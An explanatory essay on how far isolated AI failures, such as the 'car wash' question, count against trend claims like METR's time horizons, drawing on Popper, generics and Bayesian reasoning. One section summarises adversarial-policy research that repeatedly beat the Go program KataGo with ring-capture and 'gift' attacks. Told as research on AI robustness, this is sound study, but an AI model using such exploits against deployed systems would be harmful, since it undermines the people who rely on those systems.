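# Can Isolated Failures Refute Claims About AI Capability Trends?

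## Capability trends and the failures cited against them

Claims about the pace of AI progress usually rest on averages. Researchers give many tasks to many AI systems, score the results and chart how the scores change from one generation to the next. Skeptics often respond by citing a single task that a leading system got wrong. It is unclear whether, or how, one mistake should count against an average.

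One example is a question that spread online in early 2026, in which someone who wants to wash their car asks a chatbot whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to get there too. In *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, a February 2026 post on the forum Hacker News, felix089 put the question to 53 models and made each choose one of the two answers. Of these, 42 chose walking. felix089 then ran every model ten more times, and only 5 of the 11 that had been right at first were right consistently. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, answered correctly in seven of the ten runs.

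The models gave fluent reasons for their wrong answers. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a poll of models on the same question, 28 of 44 votes were for walking. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B recommended walking as healthier, better for the environment and a way to avoid looking for parking. Another Opper poll, of 25 models, came out 17 to 8 for driving. Metz (2026), in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, describes an earlier version of the question with a repair shop instead of a car wash, and the chatbots also advised walking.

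In the same year, similar models were doing research mathematics. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the mathematician Steven Strogatz describes how an AI solved the unit distance problem, a question from Paul Erdős about how many pairs in a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart. The solution combined two areas of mathematics in a way that nobody had really tried. OpenAI's announcement of a later model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems.

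These were different models. felix089's list included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) have each released several stronger models since. Still, the technology is broadly the same, and a newcomer could fairly ask what the car wash mistake shows about it. Someone who cites the mistake against a claim about what AI can do is offering a *failure counterexample*. That claim is often a *trend claim*, meaning a claim that an average measure of capability rises at some rate across successive models.

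### How researchers draw a trend line

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It produces an answer one word or part of a word at a time, usually picking each partly at random. The same question can therefore get different answers on different runs, which is how GPT-5 could be right about the car wash seven times and wrong three times. A chatbot is a language model that a company has adapted for conversation. An agent is a language model that has tools and can work through many steps. Companies also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts thousands of problems and the training strengthens whatever led to right answers. Metz explains that this works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and code.

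A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The score is commonly the share of tasks that a model gets right. A single benchmark is a poor way to measure a trend over many years. Models from five years ago score about zero on a benchmark that is still hard for this year's models, and this year's models all score near 100% on one where the older models could do some of the tasks. To measure a longer trend, researchers have to put easy and hard tasks on a common scale.

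METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, does this by measuring difficulty in human time. The method, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets it out, goes like this:

1. METR collects tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a result that a computer can score.
2. It pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it falls back on expert estimates or on times from its own quality checks.
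3. It runs each model on each task six times.
4. For each model it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time the task takes a person.

The model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human time, at which that curve crosses a stated success rate, usually 50%. In a simple form the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. Take a model with a horizon of eight hours and, to keep the numbers easy, let b be 1. On this curve the model completes 89% of one-hour tasks, 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of tasks that take a person 32 hours.

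The time horizon measures task length by how long the tasks take people, though some people misread it as the time an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. METR gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

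METR finds the trend by plotting the horizons of leading models against their release dates, on a scale where steady doubling appears as a straight line. GPT-2, from 2019, has a horizon of about two seconds, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR (2026), which revises the method, reports that the horizon in the original data doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. An exponential curve fit the data up to March 2025 much better than the linear and hyperbolic curves METR also tried.

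The time horizon has since grown faster. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts it at around five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and around twelve for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report in The Information, the update shows the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months and GPT-6 Astra completing tasks that take a person about a working week. A doubling time of 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by ten in a year, compared with a little over three for a doubling time of seven months.

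The individual time horizons are uncertain, especially the long ones. Cotra's twelve-hour figure for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its early 2026 suite and estimated the rest. By May it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones; models did worse on tasks that called for judgment.

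The slope of METR's trend is more certain than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The reanalysis did not test for the bias that would result if METR used stronger people on the harder tasks, which it may have done.

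METR's chart measures tasks by how long they take humans, so a straight line on it does not necessarily mean even progress in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. In the refitted results, difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps.

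### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI uses a different method to put models on a common scale. Its *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score for comparing models over time. The score is meaningful only relative to other models' scores and is not a percentage.

Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 162. On 23 October 2026 Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, had Fable 5.1 at 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Claude Opus 5.5 sharing first place with GPT-6 Astra. Epoch's two figures for Fable 5.1 are thus as far apart as neighbours in Lee's ranking, which is a reason not to make much of a two-point lead. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since gone to the top, according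 to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

A single number also obscures differences between domains. When Lee scored the mathematics benchmarks separately, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170, but on software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

### Who argues from failures, and who from trends

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is probably the best-known critic who argues from failures. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he responded to METR's chart and the excited social media posts about it. He called METR's collection of problems potentially very valuable, but objected that none of the posts he saw had considered that a graph of software tasks "might not generalize to literally all other aspects of cognition". He argued that companies can generate endless checkable practice material for software but not for every domain. As evidence that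 other domains might go differently, he cited a botched attempt at labelling the letter "r".

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, wants researchers to study failures to learn how a system works. "People celebrate their positive results and they try to explain away their negative results," she told Quanta Magazine. But when asked what had surprised her most in recent years, she said she would never have dreamed that models could come so far simply by training on human language and images.

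François Chollet, who designs tests that people find easy and AI systems find hard, told Metz, "AI does not have general intelligence. What it has is a lot of different ..." The leading systems failed his ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles that come without instructions, when it came out in March 2026. OpenAI has since announced that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it.

Some critics of the charts cite averages of their own. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* uses success rates on the messier half of METR's tasks. These arguments need a different answer from the car wash example.

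In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. By March, her forecasts already felt "much too conservative" to her. METR's November figure for GPT-6 Astra was a working week, or about 40 hours, though METR measured it on a changed set of tasks.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes the strongest claim. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" some time in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world without AI. They reach that date by extending several trends, including the ECI. The biggest influence on their forecast was METR's separate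 estimate that Anthropic is now making AI progress at about twice its historical rate.

The camps agree more than their headlines suggest. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx of METR as saying that people are "reading too much into the graph". Epoch, which publishes the ECI, tested whether AI could automate the institute by giving six models eleven tasks from its staff's work. Mantell and Stewart report the verdict as "not yet".

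### Why the disagreement matters

People concerned about present harm need to know what a system will do in the next case. A good average doesn't help a patient or job applicant whose case the system handles badly, and such failures are hard to foresee. "The jaggedness of AI means that the problems can come from anywhere," the economist Joshua Gans told Metz. "Jaggedness" is a common word for a very uneven mix of strengths and weaknesses. People with this concern worry that hospitals or employers will see a steep trend line and trust a system with work it will sometimes get badly wrong.

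People who worry about future risks fear the opposite mistake. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and they call for a pause or a substantial slowdown at the frontier. If they are right about 2027, a government that dismissed their warning because of the car wash failure would waste most of the time it had left. But a government that followed their advice would hold back useful work if they are wrong, based on curves drawn largely from software tasks and estimates of research speed. Many people have both concerns and need a way to interpret failures that takes both into account.

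That leaves a number of questions.

- What exactly would have to be true for the car wash answer to contradict it? Does any trend claim say such a thing?
- How far should one wrong answer move somebody who was undecided beforehand?
- The car wash question became famous because models got it wrong. How many questions did people try that nobody passed on, and does the same filter work on the successes?
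- Does a wrong answer mean that the model lacks an ability, or only that it did not use it that time?
- Why would a system that can do research mathematics fail at something a child finds easy?
- When models start passing a test, when is it fair for critics to move to a harder one?
- Can a pattern of failures show that a trend line is accurate but tracks the wrong thing?
- Which failures, if they turned up next year, ought to make a forecaster like Cotra or Lifland change the forecast?

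## Which claims a single failure can contradict

Someone who cites the car wash answer against a claim about AI is usually making an argument of this form:

1. If the claim were true, the model would not fail this task.
2. The model failed this task.
3. So the claim is false.

This form of argument, *modus tollens*, is valid, so anyone who accepts the first two steps has to accept the third. People can sometimes dispute the second step, because graders make mistakes and some questions have more than one reasonable answer. But once the failure is well established, the argument succeeds only if the first step is true, and that depends on the kind of claim being challenged.

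Five kinds of claim are common in arguments about AI. In the table, K is a kind of task, such as arithmetic or everyday planning, and D is a stated pool of tasks from which a tester draws at random.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would make it false | Does one failure contradict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | "The model succeeds at every task of kind K." | The model fails at least one task of kind K. | Yes |
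| Existential | "The model can do at least one task of kind K." | The model can do no task of kind K. | No |
| Rate | "The model succeeds on 90% of tasks drawn from D." | Its success rate on D is some other figure. | No |
| Trend | "The success rate on D rises across successive models." | The rate stays level or falls across successive models. | No |
| Generic | "Models can reason." | Unclear, because the sentence gives no quantity. | On some readings |

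Failure counterexamples work best against the kind of claim in the first row. Suppose somebody had claimed that leading chatbots get every simple everyday question right. felix089 found 42 models that chose to walk to the car wash, but one would have been enough to refute the claim, however many other questions the models answered correctly.

Skeptics make universal claims too, usually with the word "never" or "cannot". "No AI can solve an open problem that mathematicians care about" is a claim about every AI and every such problem, so a single success, the solution of the unit distance problem, refuted it.

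One success establishes an existential claim, and failures contradict it only if they cover every task of the kind. The success must be one that guessing would not produce. felix089 offered the models two answers to choose from, so a model choosing at random would be right half the time. A model can't produce a proof about unit distances that way. Failing the car wash question doesn't contradict the claim that "AI can do research mathematics", because a model can fail that question and still do research mathematics.

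### Rates, trends and Popper's problem

If a model succeeds on 90% of tasks and a tester draws 20 of them at random, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. So the first step of the argument is false for this kind of claim, because the tester should expect a failure even if the claim is true.

Enough failures can refute a claim about a score on a fixed list of tasks. If someone reports that a model got 90 of 100 benchmark questions right on a particular run, and a recount finds eleven wrong answers, the report is false. But most people who quote a benchmark score mean more broadly that the model would do about as well on other tasks of the same sort, or on the same tasks if it ran again. That is a claim about probability, which no finite run of results can strictly contradict.

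The philosopher Karl Popper explained why in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959). A fair coin can produce a run of heads of any length, with a probability that shrinks as the run grows but never reaches zero. Given enough tosses, such a run is even to be expected somewhere. If a coin came up heads on every toss, people would soon stop believing it was fair, but the tosses would not strictly contradict that hypothesis. "Probability hypotheses do not rule out anything observable," Popper wrote. This result was awkward for him because he held that a scientific theory has to be open to refutation by observation.

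Physicists nevertheless routinely reject probability hypotheses, and Popper thought they were right to. In his account, they refuse to explain a reproducible effect as a long series of accidents, which is a rule of method that logic alone does not supply. A repeatable deviation in a definite direction therefore counts against a hypothesis, but a freak result that nobody can repeat does not, because nobody can find out what really happened.

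This is hard to turn into an exact rule, because a result can be very improbable under a hypothesis and still support it. Suppose someone tosses a coin a million times and gets exactly 500,000 heads. If the coin is fair, the probability of that exact result is only about 0.0008, and every other exact result is improbable too. A rule that rejects a hypothesis whenever the observed result was very improbable under it would therefore reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair, even though 500,000 heads is the best possible evidence for it.

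The philosopher Donald Gillies proposed a way round this in his 1971 paper *A Falsifying Rule for Probability Statements*, which Popper called "a most important contribution" in a late addition to the book. Roughly, the tester chooses a set of results that would count as refuting the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the set as a whole must have a low probability, and each result in it must be much less probable than the most likely result. For the million tosses, the set could be every result at least 2,000 heads away from 500,000. A fair coin would give a result in that set about once in 16,000 experiments, and each result in it is at most about a three-thousandth as probable as an even split. Exactly 500,000 heads is the most likely result, so it would not count as refuting the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

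The tester still has to choose how improbable a result must be to count against the claim, and there is no agreed threshold. *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* (Dawid, 2004) combines Popper's programme with a view of probability as personal belief and gets a different method of falsification. These rules all make a rate claim testable by specifying what to do about improbable results, even though those results remain logically compatible with the claim.

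GPT-5 answered the car wash question wrong three times in ten. If its true rate of correct answers to that question were 90%, it would do that badly or worse about 7% of the time, so a tester who rejects hypotheses at the 5% level would keep this one. If the true rate were 99%, the chance would be about one in 9,000, and almost any tester would reject the hypothesis. If GPT-5 had been tested only once and failed, the result would depend on the tester's threshold. A single failure has a probability of 10% if the true rate is 90%, and of 1% if it is 99%. A tester who rejects at 5% would therefore keep the 90% hypothesis and reject the 99% one, while a tester who rejects at 0.5% would keep both. Whatever the threshold, the failure shifts the odds between the two hypotheses by an amount that depends on the likelihood ratio (how much more probable the failure is under one than under the other).

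Those ten runs are evidence about one question, and a thousand more runs would still cover only that question. A model could get it wrong every time and still answer 99% of everyday questions correctly, because it is one item in a very large pool. Testing the 99% figure requires sampling other questions from that pool.

A single failure is even less able to contradict a trend claim, because such a claim is about how an average changes. If last year's model passed 60 of a benchmark's 100 tasks and this year's passes 75, the average has risen by 15 points, even if the new model fails five tasks that the old one passed. Those five failures are real, but they don't contradict the claim that the average is rising. To do that, a critic would need averages for several models in a row, and a rejection rule like Gillies's to decide whether a flat stretch was more than noise.

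The five lost tasks do refute the claim that each new model is better than the last at everything. People easily confuse this with the trend claim because it sounds like a trend, but it is universal, so one lost task is enough to refute it.

METR's fitted curves also predict some failures on easy tasks. On the simple curve with an eight-hour horizon and a slope of 1, a model completes 99.8% of the tasks that take a person one minute. Chatbot users ask so many short questions that even one failure in 500 would add up to many failures. METR fitted its curves mostly to software tasks, so they don't give a definite success rate for questions about car washes. The car wash answer would contradict METR's trend claim only if that claim included a guarantee about every short task in every domain, and METR makes no such guarantee.

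### Why "models can reason" seems to survive and to fail

Many arguments about AI concern sentences like "models can reason", "chatbots make things up" and "AI understands language", which linguists call generics. Generics express a generalization about a kind of thing without indicating how many members of the kind it fits. Sarah-Jane Leslie, in *Generics*, contrasts them with quantified sentences such as "most tigers are striped". If someone asks how many ravens are black, "most" or "all" could be an answer, but "ravens are black" could not.

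Generics differ widely in how many exceptions they allow. According to *Generic Generalizations*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "dogs are mammals" seems to require every dog to be a mammal, while "ravens are black" can be true even if a few ravens are not. People even accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", one of Leslie's examples, though very few mosquitoes carry it.

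The grammar of a generic doesn't show which kind the speaker means, which may be why the argument over "models can reason" keeps repeating without resolution. Some people read the sentence like "dogs are mammals", as a claim about what models fundamentally are. On that reading, nothing that reasons could advise someone to walk to a car wash, so one such answer shows that the apparent reasoning is fake. Others read it like "ravens are black" and treat the same answer as an exception, like one pale raven. The word "can" adds to the confusion because it allows a third reading, on which a single piece of good reasoning is enough to make the claim true. Two people can therefore agree on everything the models did and still each think the other has been refuted.

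Leslie's theory of generics suggests a further reason. She holds that generics reflect a basic way of generalizing that is older and less deliberate than counting. In her view, people generalize this way more readily about striking or dangerous traits, which is why a few infected mosquitoes are enough. Some exceptions also matter more than others. People accept "ducks lay eggs" even though male ducks don't, because the males merely lack the trait. But they reject "ducks are female", although at least as many ducks are female as lay eggs, because male ducks have a rival trait instead.

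If that is right, a model that gave no answer to the car wash question would probably weaken the claim "models can reason" less than Llama 3.3 did with its fluent case for walking. Llama's talk of health and parking seems to show some other process taking the place of reasoning. Whether a wrong answer shows that a model lacks the ability, or only that it did not use it on that occasion, is a separate question. A striking failure could similarly make "chatbots give absurd advice" seem true even if they rarely do.

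Linguists and philosophers have not settled what generics mean. *Genericity* (Cohen 2022) describes two general views, and on one of them a generic is true when sufficiently many members of the kind have the property. Theorists who take that view have to say how many is sufficient, which is hard even for "birds fly". *Reconceptualising the Psychological Theory of Generics* objects that Leslie's theory describes the mental shortcuts people use to judge generics, not what generics mean. If anything, that objection makes the theory more useful for arguments about AI. If people judge "models can reason" by a shortcut that gives extra weight to vivid cases, their strong feeling that a failure has refuted the claim is poor evidence that it has.

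A practical way to make a vague claim testable is to ask the speaker for a quantity. "This model solves 80% of unseen logic puzzles of a stated kind" is duller than "models can reason", but both sides would know what would count against it.

### How both sides change the kind of claim

Critics often mistake a trend claim for a universal one. Replying to METR's chart with the car wash answer counts against the chart only if it was meant to show that models no longer make simple mistakes. Gary Marcus's response was more careful, since he aimed it at people who read the chart as a graph of cognition in general. A botched labelling job is a fair objection to that reading, but it shows only how one system did on one task at one time. To say that the trend in labelling is different, someone would need to know how fast systems are improving at it, which one botched job can't show.

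Advocates often make universal claims, and critics are entitled to take those claims literally. At the livestreamed launch of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that using it was like talking to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything, any area you need, on demand", according to PBS's *OpenAI releases hotly anticipated GPT-5 update*.

Altman gave the most sweeping version of the claim to the largest audience. He had been a little more cautious in a briefing before the launch. BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* reports that he said GPT-5 "really feels like talking to an expert in any topic". That is partly a remark about how a conversation feels, so a user could agree with it and still find that the expert was often wrong. In its written announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), OpenAI promised "expert-level intelligence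 in everyone's hands", which leaves out "anything" and "any area" and is closer to a generic.

The launch claim covers every area but not every question, since people with doctorates get things wrong too. It is false if GPT-5 falls short of a PhD-level expert in even one area. An ordinary slip in a hard calculation would not show that, but a mistake that no competent person in the area would make three times in ten does, and GPT-5 made such a mistake about the car wash. If washing cars doesn't count as an area, METR's results provide evidence from software, where the GPT-5 agent failed every time on about a third of the tasks close in length to its time horizon.

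Failure in one area is enough to refute Altman's claim about "anything", even if GPT-5 did well in others. Defenders who say that nobody takes launch-day talk literally may be right, but they are then defending a weaker claim, perhaps that GPT-5 is as useful as an expert on many topics, and they should not later go back to "anything". The refutation also does not change that time horizon or the trend of which GPT-5 is one point.

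### KataGo, the superhuman program that amateurs can beat

The clearest example of a failure that refutes some claims but not others comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid to control territory, and a player who completely surrounds a group of the opponent's stones removes it from the board. KataGo, released in 2019, was the strongest Go program available to the public when researchers set out to beat it. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search then explores possible continuations, and players measure the amount of search in "visits" per move. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

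In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. Programs like KataGo normally learn by playing against themselves, but the adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When it looked ahead, it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started from random play against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate improved.

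When KataGo played without search, the first adversary won 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. How much of a failure this is depends on the rules, because under these rules the adversary's few stones inside KataGo's territory cancelled the points there. When Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing while the result was still open, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

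A new adversary, trained the same way against the patched program, found a much worse weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, and 1,007 of 1,052 against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

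More search helped KataGo, but only gradually. With ten million visits per move, which take more than an hour to compute on a good home computer, it still lost 36 of 50 games.

The adversary is a bad Go player that human amateurs beat easily, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. People can also learn its method. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and the team's Go expert, studied the game records and then won more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot with no computer help. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would hardly ever lose to anyone. Other people have since used the method against several top programs.

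These games refute several claims about KataGo, including "KataGo beats every human" and "a program this strong will not make a mistake that a beginner would avoid". They also refute a narrow claim about rates, that KataGo without search has at least a 1% chance of winning a game against this adversary. If it did, it would lose 1,048 games in a row at most about once in 37,000 attempts. The effect is also reproducible in Popper's sense, since anyone with the programs can produce it at will.

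The claims that KataGo is superhuman on average and that Go programs grew stronger from year to year both still stand. The first is about how often KataGo beats people playing normal Go, and none of the 1,048 games was of that kind. The adversary's results cast doubt on an inference many people had drawn from these claims, that a system which keeps improving on average will also lose its worst weaknesses. Wang and colleagues chose Go partly because it should have been a favourable case for that inference, since KataGo is far above human level and trains entirely by playing against an opponent. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had found the weakness.

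In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to repair it by starting a small share of its training games, initially 0.08%, from positions where the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

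In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In one, the defender and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the old type. The researchers trained the first professional-level Go program to use a vision transformer, and ring attacks beat it too. The table gives the results for the other defences, including the earlier test from May 2023.

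| Defended program | Visits per move | New attack | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | Ring, retrained | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | "Gift" of two stones | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring, retrained | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Larger ring | 56% |
| Nine-round defender | 512 | Ring, newly trained attacker | 81% |
| Nine-round defender | 65,536 | Ring, final-round attacker | 42% |

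In the "gift" attack, which was new, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The ring attacks were mostly variations that a human would find no harder to handle than the original attack.

The same logic also applies to the repairs. Several times the defenders made it nearly true that a particular attack no longer worked, but the claim that the weakness was gone covers every attack of that kind, and each time one new adversary was enough to refute it. Tseng and colleagues therefore use a graded measure, the amount of computing needed to train an adversary that wins. The attacker that beat the nine-round defender 81% of the time used less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the defender. However, it had a harder time when the defender searched more, and Wang and colleagues had likewise found that each gain in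 win rate took more computing against a repaired KataGo than against the original.

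## How much evidence one failure carries

A failure can make a claim less likely to be true without refuting it. How much less depends on how often the failure would happen if the claim were true, compared with how often it would happen if the claim were false.

Suppose a shop has two boxes of light bulbs that look the same. In one box 10% of the bulbs are faulty, and in the other 5% are. An assistant picks up a box without knowing which it is, tests one bulb and finds it faulty. A faulty bulb is twice as likely to come from the worse box, so the *likelihood ratio* is 2 to 1 in favour of that box. Bayes' rule, named after the 18th-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, tells the assistant how to use the ratio:

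odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

If the assistant had no reason to favour either box, the odds on a bad box were 1 to 1 and are now 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. But if nine out of ten boxes in the shop were good, the odds started at 1 to 9 and are now 2 to 9, or about 18%. The faulty bulb is equally strong evidence in both cases because it doubles the odds, but the resulting probabilities differ because the starting odds did.

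### The failures that a rising trend predicts

To do the same for an AI trend, one needs to know how often a model would fail if the trend were continuing. METR's fitted curve gives an estimate. It makes the chance of success a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which means that the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = b × (ln h − ln t)

As before, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon and b is the slope. Each time the task length doubles, the odds of success shrink by a factor of 2^b. As tasks get shorter, the curve approaches 100% but never reaches it.

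Two points are enough to fix the curve for a particular model. For Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, METR (2026) gives a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, in a March analysis of how its modelling choices affect the results. Other figures in the analysis imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. (METR's original estimate for the 50% horizon was 14.5 hours, but a mistake in the fitting had made the curves too shallow.) At the 80% horizon the odds of success are 4 to 1, so with both horizons in minutes

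b = ln 4 / ln(719 / 70) ≈ 0.6

On this curve, Opus 4.6 fails about 7.3% of the tasks that take a person ten minutes. A model with twice the horizon and the same slope would still fail about 5% of them.

Even if the horizon keeps rising, we should expect some failures on short tasks for a long time. The horizon would have to reach about 380 hours, which is five more doublings, before the failure rate on ten-minute tasks fell to 1%. That would take a year and a half if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and nearly three years if it doubles every seven months.

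### One failure on a ten-minute task

Suppose Anthropic had released a successor to Opus 4.6, and nobody knew whether its horizon had doubled or stayed the same. A tester draws one ten-minute task at random from a large pool of tasks like METR's, and the new model fails it. The chance of failure was 7.3% if the horizon had stayed the same and 5% if it had doubled. The failure therefore favours no growth by about 1.5 to 1.

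Someone who was undecided between a doubling and no growth should now put the probability of no growth at about 60%. Someone who thought a doubling was ten times as likely as no growth should lower their probability of a doubling from 91% to 87%.

A failure on an easier task isn't much stronger evidence. Opus 4.6's curve predicts failure on only about 2% of one-minute tasks, so a failure there is more surprising, but it is more surprising under both hypotheses. For very short tasks, doubling the horizon divides the failure rate by about 2^b, which is 1.5 here, and the likelihood ratio on this curve can't exceed that.

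Successes are also evidence, but each one is weak evidence. A success on a ten-minute task favours the doubling by only 1.025 to 1, and it takes about 15 of them to cancel one failure. A single success on a twelve-hour task favours it by only 1.2 to 1, because the model would succeed half the time without growth and 60% of the time with it.

These numbers are only an illustration, and other reasonable ways of fitting the curve change them:

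- METR's uncorrected figures from February give a ratio of 1.4 to 1.
- METR also tried giving all models the same slope, and this version was the best at predicting results on tasks left out of the fit. It makes the curve for Opus 4.6 steeper. The failure rates on ten-minute tasks become 3.6% and 2.1%, and the ratio about 1.8 to 1.
- *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of about ten, because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty and the hard ones pull the horizon down more than the easy ones push it up. If the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 were seven minutes and the 50% horizon stayed the same, the ratio would be about 1.2 to 1.

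Ten-minute tasks also fall in the range where Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises with task length, so a smooth curve may misestimate their failure rate. Still, one failure provides evidence of less than 2 to 1 in every version above.

Models fail very easy tasks more often than METR's curve predicts, so one of METR's alternative versions sets a floor, assuming that every model fails at least 0.5% of tasks, however short. Failures from this floor are equally common whether or not the horizon has grown, so they weaken the evidence, most of all on the easiest tasks. With the shared slope, a failure on a one-minute task favours no growth by about 1.8 to 1, but adding the 0.5% floor lowers the ratio to 1.3 to 1. A failure on a trivial task can therefore be weaker evidence about growth than one on a ten-minute task, even though it may look more damning.

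Failures on easy tasks can raise a model's measured 50% horizon. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on every task shorter than 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. A few unexpected failures on short tasks flatten the whole fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. Of the models METR checked, only Opus 4.6 had a large drop, probably because it was closest to the limit of what the tasks could measure. If a critic had persuaded METR to count more of that model's silly mistakes as failures, its headline horizon might have risen.

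### How many tasks it takes

When tasks are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so weak evidence can add up to strong evidence. Say the tester draws 100 ten-minute tasks at random and the new model fails ten. On their own, ten failures at about 1.5 to 1 each would favour no growth by 48 to 1. But the 90 successes together favour the doubling by more than 9 to 1, so the combined result favours no growth by only 5 to 1. Anyone who hears only about the failures will overestimate the evidence for no growth about tenfold, even though every failure is real.

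The table shows how many tasks a tester would need to distinguish a given amount of growth from no growth, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. The calculation uses the curve for Opus 4.6, with the slope unchanged, and assumes the tasks are independent.

| Task length | Growth in horizon | Failure rate without growth | Failure rate with growth | One failure favours no growth by | Tasks needed |
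|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Doubles | 7.3% | 5% | 1.5 to 1 | About 1,100 |
| 12 hours | Doubles | 50% | 40% | 1.25 to 1 | About 260 |
| 10 minutes | Tenfold | 7.3% | 2% | 3.7 to 1 | About 160 |
| 12 hours | Tenfold | 50% | 20% | 2.5 to 1 | About 30 |

A single failure is stronger evidence on a short task than on a long one, but a tester can learn more from a batch of long tasks. Models pass nearly all short tasks whether or not their capabilities have grown, so most results on those tasks provide very little evidence. Every result on a task close to the model's horizon provides some.

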